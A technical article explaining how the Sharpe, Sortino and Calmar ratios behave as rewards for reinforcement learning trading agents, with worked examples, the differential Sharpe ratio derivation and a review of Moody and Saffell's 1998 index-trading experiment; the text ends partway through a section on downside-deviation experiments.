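# Sharpe, Sortino and Calmar ratios as rewards for reinforcement learning traders

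## Trading as a reinforcement learning problem, and what the three ratios measure

In reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. A trading agent buys and sells financial assets, usually in a simulation that replays past prices, and its designer decides what number it receives as a reward after each step. Profit is the obvious choice, but many researchers instead use one of the ratios by which investors judge fund managers. Each ratio divides profit by a measure of risk. The Sharpe ratio divides by the variability of returns, the Sortino ratio by the typical size of shortfalls, and the Calmar ratio by the worst fall from a peak. *The Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Finance* (Pippas, Ludvig and Turkay, 2024) surveyed 167 publications from 1996 to 2022 and found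 that profit was the most common kind of reward, followed by risk-adjusted measures such as the Sharpe ratio.

An older type of machine-learning trading system uses a model to forecast prices and a separate rule to turn the forecasts into trades. The model learns to make its forecast errors small, which is not quite what an investor wants, since a slightly better forecast can still lead to worse trades. Pippas and colleagues count this mismatch among the main arguments for reinforcement learning, where the designer can train the agent directly on the investor's own measure of performance. However, the Sharpe, Sortino and Calmar ratios were created to grade finished track records, and they behave differently when an agent is learning to maximise them.

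### A trader of one asset

In a simple case, an agent can hold one asset, such as a stock index, or cash. At each time step, which may be a minute, a day or a month, it observes recent prices, its current position and perhaps interest rates or other indicators, then chooses its next position, $F_t$. *Reinforcement Learning for Trading* (Moody and Saffell, 1998) uses three positions: long (+1), where the agent owns the asset; cash (0); and short (−1), where it has sold borrowed units of the asset and gains if the price falls. Other designs allow any fraction in between. The policy is the rule that maps observations to positions, and the agent learns by adjusting the policy's parameters.

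The observation should include the agent's current position because trading costs money. An agent in cash has to pay trading costs to go long, while one that is already long can stay long without paying them, so the best choice today depends on yesterday's choice. Studies often also assume that the agent is too small for its trades to affect prices, which leaves trading costs as the main link between one decision and the next.

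Write $r_t$ for the proportional change in the asset's price over step $t$, $r^f_t$ for the interest that cash earns over the same step (the risk-free rate), and $\delta$ for the cost of trading as a fraction of the amount traded. The agent's return, the proportional change in the value of its account after costs, is then

$$R_t = r^f_t + F_{t-1}\,(r_t - r^f_t) - \delta\,|F_t - F_{t-1}|.$$

In each step, the agent earns the price change on the position it held at the end of the previous step, then pays a cost to move to its new position. If cash pays 0.2%, trading costs 0.1%, and the asset rises 3% while the agent is long, an agent that then flips to short trades twice its position, pays 0.2%, and ends the step with a return of 2.8%. If it had been short all along, it would have lost 2.6%. Moody and Saffell use this additive form for trades of a fixed size. For an account that reinvests its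 profits, they multiply a growth factor by a cost factor. Within a step, the two versions differ only by the product of two small numbers.

After each step the agent also receives its reward, $g_t$. The quantity it tries to make large, on average, is the discounted sum of the rewards still to come,

$$G_t = g_{t+1} + \gamma\, g_{t+2} + \gamma^2 g_{t+3} + \dots$$

where the discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts; at $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward a hundred steps later than the next one still counts for about 37% of its face value. Pippas and colleagues compare the sum to the price of a bond, which discounts each future coupon in much the same way. When an episode has a fixed end, a designer may also set $\gamma$ to 1 and count every step equally.

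A raw-profit reward fits this scheme easily. It can be the change in account value in money, the return $R_t$, or the log return, $\log(1+R_t)$. Without discounting, the money changes add up to the total profit, and the log returns add up to the logarithm of the account's total growth. The first two versions don't account for how uneven the returns are. The log return penalizes unevenness very slightly. Six months at a steady 2% give a log total of 11.9%, while the six uneven months in the example below, which have the same average, give 11.7%. A designer who wants the agent to avoid risk will generally want a stronger penalty.

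### Three ways to divide by risk

William Sharpe introduced his measure in 1966 and called it the reward-to-variability ratio. As Kidd (2011), in *The Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio*, explains, he meant it as a forecast of what a risky asset would pay relative to a safe one, and only later did users start to compute it from past returns. In that historical form it is

$$\text{Sharpe ratio} = \frac{\bar R - r^f}{\sigma},$$

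where $\bar R$ is the mean return over the period and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the returns. If the risk-free rate changes from step to step, the careful procedure is to subtract it from each return first and compute both parts of the ratio from the differences. Moody and Saffell leave the risk-free rate out of their formula for the ratio, although the results they report are for returns in excess of the interest on three-month Treasury bills.

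Anyone can earn the interest on cash without skill or risk, so the ratio should measure only the return a trader earns above it. Omitting the subtraction is a mistake when the ratio serves as a reward and position sizes vary, even though the interest is only about 0.02% per trading day when cash pays 5% a year.

A standard deviation treats a return far above the mean exactly like one equally far below it. Harry Markowitz had already proposed a one-sided measure in 1959, according to Kidd (2012), in *The Sortino Ratio*, but set it aside because it was too laborious to compute at the time. The ratio that made the idea popular bears the name of Frank Sortino of the Pension Research Institute. It replaces the risk-free rate with a target return $\tau$ that the investor chooses, and the standard deviation with the downside deviation:

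$$\text{Sortino ratio} = \frac{\bar R - \tau}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min(R_t-\tau,\,0)^2}}.$$

Returns above the target enter the sum as zeros, but they still count in $T$, the number of returns. Kidd reports that analysts often mistakenly divide by the number of shortfalls alone. The target may be zero, the risk-free rate, or the return of an index, and Sortino ratios with different targets are not comparable.

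The Calmar ratio comes from the world of managed futures accounts. Terry Young, who ran the firm California Managed Accounts, published it in a trade journal in 1991 and built the name from the initials of his firm and its newsletter, California Managed Accounts Reports. It is

$$\text{Calmar ratio} = \frac{\text{annualised return}}{\text{largest drawdown}},$$

with both parts measured over the same period, which Young set at 36 months. A drawdown is the fall in the account's value from its highest point so far, as a fraction of that high point. The denominator therefore depends on the path of the account. The other two ratios depend only on the collection of returns, in whatever order they came.

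### Six months of returns

If an agent's account returns +4, −2, +3, −1, +6 and +2% in six successive months, and the risk-free rate and the Sortino target are both zero, the mean monthly return is 2% and the standard deviation is 3.03%, so the Sharpe ratio is about 0.66. This uses the usual sample formula, which divides the sum of squared deviations by five, one less than the number of months. Dividing by six gives a ratio of 0.72, but the difference shrinks as the record gets longer. Only the two losing months count towards the downside deviation, which is the square root of (4 + 1)/6, or 0.91%, so the Sortino ratio is about 2.19. The largest drawdown is the second month's 2% loss, because the account reaches a new high before it loses another 1%. The six months compound to a gain of 12.4%, or 26.3% a year, so the Calmar ratio over this short period is about 13.1.

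| Monthly returns (%) | Sharpe | Sortino | Largest drawdown | Calmar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4, −2, +3, −1, +6, +2 | 0.66 | 2.19 | 2.0% | 13.1 |
| +4, −2, +3, −1, **+12**, +2 | 0.60 | 3.29 | 2.0% | 20.5 |
| +4, **−2, −1**, +3, +6, +2 | 0.66 | 2.19 | 3.0% | 8.8 |

In the second row, the fifth month earns 12% instead of 6%. The investor makes more money, but the Sharpe ratio falls because the mean return rises by half, from 2% to 3%, while the standard deviation rises by almost two thirds, to 4.98%. If the other five months stay the same, the ratio peaks when the fifth month earns about 5.7%, and any further gain lowers it. An agent rewarded with the Sharpe ratio would therefore do better to sell early in a rally. The Sortino and Calmar ratios both rise, because the gain increases their numerators and doesn't change their denominators.

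The third row has the same six returns as the first, but with the two losses in a row. Reordering the returns does not change their mean, standard deviation or downside deviation, so the Sharpe and Sortino ratios stay the same. But the account now falls by 2% and then by another 1% before it recovers, a drawdown of 2.98%, and the Calmar ratio drops by a third. The order of losses is a large part of the risk for someone who has borrowed to trade, or whose clients leave after a bad spell, and of the three ratios only the Calmar depends on it.

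The Sortino ratio is also sensitive to its settings. Over the same six months, raising the target from zero to 1% a month lowers the ratio from 2.19 to 0.68. With the target at zero, dividing by the two losing months instead of all six, a mistake Kidd describes, gives 1.26. The ratio also relies on few observations. Kidd gives the example of the Japanese stock market, which rose every year from 1980 to 1989, with no monthly loss worse than 12%, and then fell 39% in 1990.

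### Putting ratios on a yearly scale

People usually quote these ratios per year. If returns are independent from month to month, the yearly mean is 12 times the monthly mean, but the standard deviation is only $\sqrt{12}$ times as large, because good and bad months partly cancel. The yearly Sharpe ratio is therefore $\sqrt{12}$ times the monthly one, so the example's 0.66 becomes 2.28. For daily returns the factor is $\sqrt{252}$, because a year has 252 trading days. *The Sharpe Ratio* (Gundersen, 2022) recommends converting everything to one time scale in this way before comparing strategies.

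The shortcut depends heavily on that independence. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, showed that multiplying by $\sqrt{12}$ is right only under very special circumstances, and found a hedge fund whose yearly ratio was as much as 65% too high because its monthly returns were correlated with each other. The conversion is even less reliable for the Sortino ratio. Kidd quotes an analyst who took the monthly returns of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from 2001 to 2010, with a target of 5% a year. The monthly downside deviation was 3.71%, which the square-root rule turns into 12.84% a year, but the ten yearly returns contained only four shortfalls and gave a very different figure. The Calmar ratio's numerator is a yearly rate whatever the length of the record, but its largest drawdown can grow and never shrink as the record gets longer, so a ratio over six months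 looks flattering next to one over Young's 36 months.

Annualisation hardly matters for training. Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant may call for different settings in the learning algorithm, but it does not change which policy is best. Annualisation does matter when readers compare results from different studies.

### The size of the bet drops out

Subtract the risk-free rate from the agent's return and what remains is

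$$R_t - r^f_t = F_{t-1}\,(r_t - r^f_t) - \delta\,|F_t - F_{t-1}|.$$

Each term on the right contains the position exactly once, so if the agent halves every position, every excess return halves too. The mean and standard deviation also halve, which leaves the Sharpe ratio unchanged. The same holds for the Sortino ratio if its target is the risk-free rate. A trader who stakes 10% of the account therefore gets the same score as one who stakes all of it on the same signals. The Calmar ratio changes slightly because of compounding. In the six-month example, with a risk-free rate of zero, halving the positions lowers it from 13.1 to 12.6.

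The result holds only if trading costs are proportional to position size and the risk-free rate is subtracted from returns. A fixed fee per order reduces returns proportionally more on small positions, while an order big enough to push the price against the trader does so on large ones. To see the effect of the risk-free rate, suppose that cash pays 0.5% a month and the six returns of the example already include that interest. With the interest subtracted, the Sharpe ratio is 0.49 at any position size. If the designer forgets to subtract it, the full-sized trader scores 0.66, the half-sized trader 0.82, and a trader at one tenth of the size 2.14, because the smallest trader's return is mostly the steady 0.5% interest, with little variation around it. A reward with this error encourages the agent to trade as little as possible.

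Even without the error, a ratio reward does not favor one overall position size over another, so the size has to be set another way, such as with a position limit or a volatility target. If the reward is raw profit and the strategy makes money on average, the agent will increase its positions to whatever limit the designer has set, because doubling them doubles the expected profit.

### Why a ratio is not a sum of rewards

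An agent maximises the sum of its rewards, one for each step. Total profit fits this form because it is the sum of the profits of the steps. The Sharpe ratio cannot be divided this way. If a fixed function gave each month's return its own contribution, raising one month from 6 to 12% would change the total by the same amount whatever the other months had been. In the example, this change lowers the ratio from 0.66 to 0.60. But if the same month is placed among five others that earned 10, 14, 11, 13 and 12%, the change raises the ratio from 3.9 to 8.5, because the 6% was well below the rest. A return's effect on the ratio therefore depends on all the other returns, including those that have not happened yet.

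Splitting the period into shorter ones does not help, because the Sharpe ratios of the parts do not add up or average to the ratio of the whole. In the example, the Sharpe ratio is 0.52 for the first three months, 0.66 for the last three, and 0.66 for the whole period. The ratios of the two parts sum to 1.18 and average 0.59. The Sortino ratio has the same problem, and so does the Calmar ratio, where one bad stretch determines the denominator for the entire record.

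Moody and Saffell treat performance as a function of the whole sequence of returns, $U(R_1, R_2, \dots, R_T)$. The agent could receive this value as its only reward, at the end of the episode. That reward matches the goal, but learning from it is slow because a single number after a thousand daily trades gives very little information about which trades were good.

Two workarounds are common. The first is a windowed ratio reward, which gives the agent the ratio over, say, the last 20 returns at every step. It is easy to program and gives immediate feedback, but each return counts toward 20 successive rewards and then drops out. When an old loss leaves the window, the reward jumps even if the agent did nothing that day, and the agent has no information about the cause unless its observation includes the recent returns. A short window also makes the estimate very noisy, and the Sortino ratio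 is not finite when the window contains no losses.

The second workaround is a differential ratio. The program keeps running averages to compute the ratio so far, and the reward at each step approximates how much the newest return has changed it. Unlike ratios, these changes can be added together, so the rewards sum to roughly the total change in the ratio. Moody and his colleagues derived this method for the Sharpe ratio in the late 1990s, and Pippas and colleagues note that the same derivation could yield step-by-step versions of other performance measures.

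## The differential Sharpe ratio and the index trader it was built for

John Moody and Lizhong Wu devised the differential Sharpe ratio for traders that keep learning while they trade. Recomputing the ordinary Sharpe ratio over such a trader's whole history at every step would be wasteful. Saffell (2005), in *Knowledge Discovery for Time Series*, derives the differential ratio and describes the learning algorithm Moody's group used with it and the stock-index trader on which they tested both.

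### From two running averages to a reward

The program stores two numbers, a running average of returns, $A$, and a running average of squared returns, $B$. In what follows, $R_t$ is the return above the risk-free rate. When a new return arrives, both averages move a small part of the way towards it:

$$A_t = A_{t-1} + \eta\,(R_t - A_{t-1}), \qquad B_t = B_{t-1} + \eta\,(R_t^2 - B_{t-1}).$$

The adaptation rate $\eta$ is the weight of the newest return. At $\eta = 0.01$, each average moves one hundredth of the way to the new value, and older returns fade gradually. The variance of a set of numbers is the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean, so the running Sharpe ratio is

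$$S_t = \frac{A_t}{\sqrt{B_t - A_t^2}}.$$

If $\eta$ were zero, the new return would have no influence and $S_t$ would equal $S_{t-1}$. For a small positive $\eta$, the ratio changes by roughly $\eta$ times its rate of change at $\eta = 0$:

$$S_t \approx S_{t-1} + \eta\, D_t.$$

That rate of change, $D_t$, is the differential Sharpe ratio. To work it out, write $A$ and $B$ for the averages before the update and $R$ for the new return. As $\eta$ rises from zero, the numerator of the ratio changes at the rate $R - A$, and the variance underneath it at the rate $(R^2 - B) - 2A(R - A)$. The quotient rule then gives

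$$D = \frac{R-A}{(B-A^2)^{1/2}} - \frac{A\,\left[(R^2-B) - 2A(R-A)\right]}{2\,(B-A^2)^{3/2}}.$$

Over a common denominator, the two terms in $A^2(R-A)$ cancel, which leaves

$$D = \frac{B\,(R-A) - \tfrac{1}{2}A\,(R^2-B)}{(B-A^2)^{3/2}}.$$

The first term in the numerator rewards a return above the running average. When $A$ is positive, the second term lowers the reward if the squared return is larger than usual, whether the return was a gain or a loss, and raises it slightly if the squared return is smaller than usual. The denominator keeps the reward on the same scale whether the account moves by 1% or 10% a day.

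Anyone who programs this reward from a later paper risks copying a misprinted formula. *An Automated FX Trading System Using Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Dempster and Leemans, 2004) prints the running Sharpe ratio as $A/B$, although its formula for $D$ is correct. *The Recurrent Reinforcement Learning Crypto Agent* (Borrageiro, Firoozye and Barucca, 2022) prints $A - A^2$ instead of $B - A^2$ in the denominator of $D$. The program also needs some initial returns to set $A$ and $B$, because the denominator of $D$ is zero if both start at zero.

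### The reward in numbers

A trader with an average daily return of 0.05% and a standard deviation of 1% has a running Sharpe ratio of 0.05 per day, or about 0.8 per year, and $B$ is 0.00010025. If the trader gains 3% the next day, the first term of the numerator is 0.00010025 × 0.0295, or 2.957 millionths, and the second is 0.200 millionths. The denominator is one millionth, so $D$ is 2.76. With $\eta = 0.01$, the formula gives a predicted rise of 0.0276 in the running ratio. The exact update raises it from 0.0500 to 0.0766, a rise of 0.0266.

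The formula is easier to read in units of the running standard deviation $\sigma = \sqrt{B-A^2}$. If $z = (R-A)/\sigma$ is the number of standard deviations by which the latest return beat the running average, and $S = A/\sigma$ is the running ratio before the update, then

$$D = z - \frac{S}{2}\,(z^2 - 1).$$

The reward is therefore a standardised profit, $z$, less a penalty for returns of unusual size, weighted by the running Sharpe ratio. When the ratio per step is low, the penalty on any single return is small. The table compares the daily trader above with one whose running ratio is 1 per step, both with a standard deviation of 1%.

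| Latest return | D when S = 0.05 | D when S = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −3% | −3.26 | −11.5 |
| −1% | −1.05 | −3.5 |
| 0% | −0.03 | −1.0 |
| +1% | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| +2% | 1.88 | 1.0 |
| +3% | 2.76 | 0.5 |
| +10% | 7.50 | −31 |
| +20% | 10.02 | −161 |
| +30% | 7.55 | −391 |

In the middle column, the rewards for gains and losses of up to 3% are close to the returns. In the right-hand column, a gain of 3% gets no more reward than a gain of 1%, and a gain of 10% gets a large penalty.

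### How large a gain has to be before it is penalised

Multiplied out, the numerator of $D$ is $-\tfrac{1}{2}AR^2 + BR - \tfrac{1}{2}AB$, a quadratic in the latest return. When $A$ is positive, its graph is a parabola that opens downwards. The slope of $D$ is $(B - AR)/(B-A^2)^{3/2}$, so the reward peaks at

$$R^* = \frac{B}{A},$$

and any further gain lowers it. (When $A$ is negative the parabola opens upwards, and the agent may gain by taking more risk.) Saffell considers the peak a flaw, because few investors think of a large profit as a risk, and gives it as a reason to prefer a reward based on downside deviation. Borrageiro and colleagues repeat the complaint.

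How much it matters depends on the size of $B/A$. Since $A = S\sigma$ and $B = \sigma^2 + A^2$, the peak can be rewritten as

$$R^* = \sigma\left(S + \frac{1}{S}\right).$$

For the daily trader with $S = 0.05$, the peak is at 20.05 standard deviations, a gain of about 20% in one day. At the same $S$, a more volatile asset has its peak at the same number of standard deviations, so with a daily standard deviation of 4%, the gain would have to exceed 80%. With $S = 1$, the peak is at only two standard deviations. The average return accounts for one of them, so the trader passes the peak whenever it beats its own average by more than one standard deviation. If returns are normally distributed, that happens on about 16% of steps.

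A Sharpe ratio of 1 per step is rare at short intervals. On daily data, it corresponds to almost 16 a year. A good strategy with a yearly ratio of 1 has a daily ratio of 0.063, which puts the peak at 16 standard deviations. With monthly steps, the same strategy has a ratio of 0.29 per step and the peak falls to 3.8 standard deviations. With yearly steps, it falls to two. The familiar examples of a Sharpe ratio that drops after a big profit usually have a few long steps and a high ratio. In the earlier six-month example, the ratio peaked when the fifth month earned about 5.7%, which is the average squared return of the other five months (6.8, in squared percentage points) divided by their average return (1.2%).

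The formula worked in that example, even though the example used the ordinary Sharpe ratio, because the exact running ratio after an update also peaks at $R = B/A$, whatever the value of $\eta$. However, the approximation exaggerates the fall beyond the peak. For the trader with $S = 1$, a 30% gain gives $D = -391$, which at $\eta = 0.01$ predicts that the ratio will drop by 3.9. The exact ratio drops from 1 to 0.42. For the trader with $S = 0.05$, no gain can push the exact ratio below its starting value at this $\eta$, but $D$ turns negative for gains beyond about 40 standard deviations.

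The penalty on large individual gains therefore hardly matters for a trader that acts at least daily and has a realistic Sharpe ratio. It matters more for monthly traders with good results, and for any agent whose ratio is unrealistically high during training, for example because the agent has memorised the training prices.

The risk penalty as a whole is still important, because average profits are small too. Suppose the daily trader's running averages match its strategy, and it then doubles every position. Its average return rises by 0.05 standard deviations, which adds 0.05 to the average $D$. But its variance quadruples, which increases the penalty by 0.075, so the average $D$ falls by 0.025 overall. Halving every position also lowers the average $D$, by 0.006. While the running averages stay where they are, the agent earns the most reward by keeping its positions the same size.

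### Choosing the adaptation rate

The adaptation rate $\eta$ determines how much of the past $A$ and $B$ reflect, although it does not appear in the formula for $D$. They reflect roughly the last $1/\eta$ steps, so Saffell describes $\eta = 0.01$ as a time scale of 100 periods. That is about five months of daily trading, or more than eight years of monthly trading. A smaller $\eta$ makes the running ratio smoother but slower to reflect changes in the policy or the market.

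Steinmeister (2019), in *Less is more*, trained traders on monthly stock-index data and chose $\eta = 0.08$, a memory of about a year. He chose it because the reward peaks at a return of $B/A$, and both averages reflect how the agent traded in the past. If they adjust too slowly as the agent improves, they can delay learning or prevent the agent from finding a good policy.

A fast rate has a cost as well. If returns are independent, the running ratio strays from its true value by a typical error of about $\sqrt{\eta/(2-\eta)}$. For a daily trader whose true ratio is 0.05, this error can easily be larger than the ratio itself:

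| η | Memory (days) | Typical error in S | Share of days with A below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 12.5 | 0.20 | 40% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.07 | 24% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 1% |

The last column assumes normally distributed returns. At $\eta = 0.01$, the running average of this profitable trader is negative on about a quarter of days, and on those days the quadratic term rewards large moves instead of penalising them. A lucky stretch that lifts the running ratio from 0.05 to 0.19 brings the peak closer, from 20 standard deviations to about 5.4. Monthly traders can use a larger $\eta$ because their ratio per step is larger. With a true ratio of 0.24 a month and $\eta = 0.08$, the average is negative in about 12% of months.

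Dempster and Leemans built a currency trader with an outer program that periodically searched for better values of $\eta$ and four other settings: the learning rate, the trading cost assumed in training and two risk limits. The program adjusted one setting at a time, trying 15 random values around the current one and keeping the value with the best trade-off between recent profit and risk. This lets the memory change with the market, but each search is another chance to pick a setting that only suited the recent past.

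### Learning through past positions

Most reinforcement learning algorithms treat the reward as a black box and learn by trial and error which actions tend to increase it. A trader too small to move prices can do better, because what a slightly different position would have earned can be calculated exactly from the formula for its return. Moody's group used this fact in an algorithm called recurrent reinforcement learning.

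A very simple policy multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and passes the sum through tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The output is the position $F_t$. One of the inputs is the previous position, $F_{t-1}$, which makes the policy recurrent. If the trader may only be fully long or fully short, the program uses the smooth output during learning and rounds it when trading.

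Let $\theta$ stand for the weights. After each step, the algorithm works out how $D$ would have changed if the weights had been slightly different:

$$\frac{dD_t}{d\theta} \approx \frac{dD_t}{dR_t}\left[\frac{dR_t}{dF_t}\frac{dF_t}{d\theta} + \frac{dR_t}{dF_{t-1}}\frac{dF_{t-1}}{d\theta}\right].$$

The new position, $F_t$, affects the latest return only through trading costs, while the previous position, $F_{t-1}$, also determined the profit or loss. If the asset beat cash, a larger long position would have earned more, so the algorithm, allowing for costs, shifts the weights in the direction that would have made $F_{t-1}$ larger.

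But $F_{t-1}$ itself depended on $F_{t-2}$, which depended on $F_{t-3}$, and so on. The algorithm handles the whole chain with one recursion:

$$\frac{dF_t}{d\theta} \approx \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial\theta} + \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial F_{t-1}}\frac{dF_{t-1}}{d\theta}.$$

The first term is the direct effect of the weights on today's position, and the second is their indirect effect through yesterday's. The algorithm stores yesterday's derivative and reuses it, so it doesn't have to reprocess the full history. The stored derivative is slightly inaccurate because the weights have changed since then, but the error is negligible when each change is small. The algorithm then adds a small multiple of $dD_t/d\theta$ to the weights and waits for the next return.

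The same procedure works with raw profit as the reward, and only the factor $dD_t/dR_t$ changes. It is 1 at every step for raw profit and $(1 - Sz)/\sigma$ for the differential Sharpe ratio. For the daily trader with $S = 0.05$, the algorithm gives a day with a 3% gain about 85% of the weight of an average day, and a day with a 3% loss about 115%. With $S = 1$, it gives no weight to a return one standard deviation above the average and double weight to a return one standard deviation below it.

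The method treats $A$ and $B$ as constants when it computes the gradient, although they depend on the agent's earlier trades. It also uses only the immediate reward. Saffell tried discounted future rewards and found little advantage for these problems. He also tried adding random noise to the positions to make the agent explore, but this helped little because market data are already noisy enough.

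He tested the algorithm on artificial prices with short-lived trends that a trader could exploit. One agent, which learned from scratch while paying trading costs of 0.5%, traded badly for about 2,000 steps and well for the remaining 8,000. In a set of 100 trials, agents trained on the first 1,000 prices and kept learning over the next 9,000. All finished with positive Sharpe ratios, and they traded less often when costs rose from 0.2% to 1%. The algorithm can therefore find a known pattern and take costs into account.

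Dempster and Leemans found that, with live-style currency data, sudden jumps in exchange rates could make their trader's weights very large, so they scaled all the weights down whenever one reached a limit. The trader also switched positions from one price to the next, which was expensive. They reduced the switching by computing the position a second time after each update and acting on the newer result.

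### The 1998 index experiment

Moody and Saffell then tried the reward on real prices. Each month, their trader chose between a long and a short position in the S&P 500, with dividends reinvested. A long position earned the return on the index, and a short position earned twice the interest on three-month Treasury bills minus the return on the index. Each trade cost 0.5% of the amount traded.

The data ran from January 1950 to December 1994, and the test covered the last 25 years. The inputs were 84 monthly financial and economic series, with the economic ones delayed by a month because governments publish them late. Saffell adds that the program condensed these into 15 combinations, using only data from before 1970. At the start of each test year, the program retrained the traders on the previous 20 years. The recurrent learner used the first ten years to adjust its weights and the other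 ten to decide when to stop training, a common guard against memorising the data.

Its competitor used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the total future reward of each possible action and picks the action with the highest estimate. The Q-learning trader needed two neural networks with a total of 1,052 adjustable parameters, while the recurrent learner had 17. Saffell explains the gap with a simple case in which the trader already knows the next return. The best policy is to go long if the return is positive and short if it is negative, which takes a single unit. Q-learning reaches the same decision but has to estimate the reward for every combination of return and position, which is a much more complicated function.

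The researchers trained 30 recurrent traders and 10 Q-learning traders from different random starting weights. They ran fewer Q-learning traders because each one took about 25 hours, compared with ten minutes for a recurrent trader. They then set each group's position every month by majority vote.

| Strategy, 1970–1994 | Sharpe ratio (yearly) | Total profit | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent learner, majority vote | 0.83 | 5,860% | 17.8% |
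| Q-learning, majority vote | 0.63 | 3,359% | 15.2% |
| Buy and hold | 0.34 | 1,348% | 11.3% |

Much of the advantage came from a few episodes. Both groups were short during the oil shock of 1974 and the crash of 1987, and both profited from high Treasury bill rates in the early 1980s. The recurrent group stayed long through the market's fall around the Gulf War, while the Q-learning group was short. The Q-learning group switched positions much more often, and Moody and Saffell suggest this may explain its weaker result.

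They also measured which inputs most influenced the recurrent traders. The strongest influence was the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates in the 1970s, the trend in corporate bond yields in the 1980s, and the trend in Treasury bill rates in the early 1990s. A trader that had stopped learning in 1970 would have relied on relationships that later weakened.

The results are less certain than the table suggests. Saffell notes that the vote did much better than the average member of the group, so 0.83 overstates what a single trader would typically have achieved. Moody and Saffell report that both methods beat buy and hold by a statistically significant margin, but their trials differed only in the random starting weights. All the trials covered the same 25 years, so the test does not measure how much the results depended on that period. If monthly returns are independent, a yearly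 Sharpe ratio measured over 25 years has a standard error of about 0.2, which is as large as the gap between the two learning methods. The fixed trading cost is also a simplification. Borrageiro and colleagues object that real costs vary, for instance with the time of day, though this matters more for a trader that acts every few minutes than for one that acts monthly.

Even if we take its results at face value, the experiment compares two learning algorithms. It includes no trader trained on raw profit, so it cannot show whether the differential Sharpe ratio was a better reward than profit.

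The two rewards would in any case have favoured nearly the same policy. Before costs, a trader that is always fully long or fully short earns either the index's excess return or its negative. The square is the same either way, so the trader's choices do not affect its average squared return, and its Sharpe ratio rises exactly when its average return rises. To improve the ratio in any other way, the trader would have needed the option of holding cash or taking smaller positions.

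## Rewards that penalise only losses: the downside deviation and Calmar ratios

The 1998 index trader was always fully long or fully short, so it could not change its average squared return, but it could have changed how much of that average came from losses. A trader that is right about the largest monthly moves and wrong only about small ones has a small downside deviation. A reward that counts only losses as risk therefore lets even this kind of trader learn to reduce risk as well as increase profit.

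### A step-by-step reward for the downside deviation ratio

Saffell derives such a reward for the downside deviation ratio, which is the Sortino ratio with a target of zero. The method is the one that produced the differential Sharpe ratio. The program keeps the same running average of returns, $A$, and replaces the average of squared returns with an average of squared losses, $d^2$:

$$d_t^2 = d_{t-1}^2 + \eta\,\left(\min(R_t,0)^2 - d_{t-1}^2\right).$$

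The running ratio is $A_t/d_t$, and the reward is again its rate of change as $\eta$ rises from zero. Liu and Yang (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment*, use the same reward for a stock portfolio and give one formula for gains and another for losses. With $A$ and $d$ for the averages before the update and $R$ for the new return, they are

$$D^- = \frac{R-\tfrac12 A}{d} \quad (R>0), \qquad D^- = \frac{R-\tfrac12 A}{d} - \frac{A R^2}{2d^3} \quad (R\le 0).$$

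The reward rises in a straight line with the size of a gain, so a larger gain always earns a larger reward and never counts as risk. A gain smaller than half the running average return still lowers the ratio. For the daily trader of the earlier examples, with an average return of 0.05%, that threshold is 0.025%. The formula for losses has an extra term that grows with the square of the loss.

The table compares the two differential rewards for the same two traders as before. If their returns are normally distributed, the running downside deviation is 0.68% for the trader with a Sharpe ratio of 0.05 per step and 0.27% for the one with a ratio of 1. The two rewards have different units, so their values can be compared only within each column.

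| Latest return | Sharpe reward, S = 0.05 | Downside reward, S = 0.05 | Sharpe reward, S = 1 | Downside reward, S = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3% | −3.26 | −5.17 | −11.5 | −230 |
| −1% | −1.05 | −1.59 | −3.5 | −30 |
| 0% | −0.03 | −0.04 | −1.0 | −1.8 |
| +1% | 0.95 | 1.44 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| +3% | 2.76 | 4.38 | 0.5 | 9.1 |
| +10% | 7.50 | 14.7 | −31 | 35 |
| +30% | 7.55 | 44.1 | −391 | 107 |

For the trader with the realistic daily ratio, the choice of reward makes little difference on ordinary days. Under both, a 3% loss lowers the reward about 1.18 times as much as a 3% gain raises it. The two rewards differ noticeably only for gains so large that they almost never happen in a day. For the trader with a ratio of 1, they differ on every step with a gain, and the downside reward penalises a 3% loss very heavily because this trader's losses are normally tiny.

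When the running average return is negative, as it often is early in training, the formula's extra term changes sign and a very large loss can earn a positive reward. Suppose the running ratio is −0.5 and the account loses ten times its downside deviation in one step. With $\eta = 0.01$, the exact ratio rises from −0.50 to −0.42, because the loss enlarges the denominator proportionally more than it lowers the numerator.

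### Where the denominator fails

If both averages start at zero, $d$ is zero and the reward is undefined until the first loss. Just after a small first loss, the reward is very large. If $\eta$ is 0.01 and the first loss is 0.1%, then $d$ is only 0.01%, and a gain of 1% on the next day earns a reward of about 100. Later, when $d$ has settled at 0.68%, the same gain earns 1.44. An agent that learns from both days will learn almost entirely from the first. The program can start the averages from a batch of returns that includes losses, or set a minimum for $d$, but that minimum then determines the size of the reward whenever losses are rare. Even after $d$ has settled, 100 days without a loss shrink it by about 40%, and the same gain then earns about 65% more.

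The target matters because it can remove a useful property of ratios, which is that they do not change with position size. Suppose a strategy alternates between months of +3% and −1% while cash pays nothing. With a target of zero, its Sortino ratio is 1.41 at any position size. With a target of 0.5% a month, the ratio is 0 at half size, 0.47 at full size and 0.85 at double size. A target above the interest on cash therefore pushes the agent towards larger positions, since small ones cannot reach the target however good the signals are. A target below the interest on cash pushes it towards smaller positions.

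The denominator is also estimated from few returns. If daily returns are normal with an average near zero, the 2.3% of days more than two standard deviations below the average account for about 26% of the squared losses. Estimating the average squared loss then takes two and a half times as many returns as estimating the variance to the same relative precision. A monthly trader with $\eta = 0.08$ bases its estimate on about a year of returns, which for a good strategy may include five losing months.

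### The original experiments

Saffell first compared the two rewards on artificial prices. He generated ten series with short-lived trends and drew the random shocks from a skewed distribution, so that large moves were more common in one direction. The traders could go long, go short or stay out. For each reward he trained 100 traders, ten on each series, each from a random starting point.

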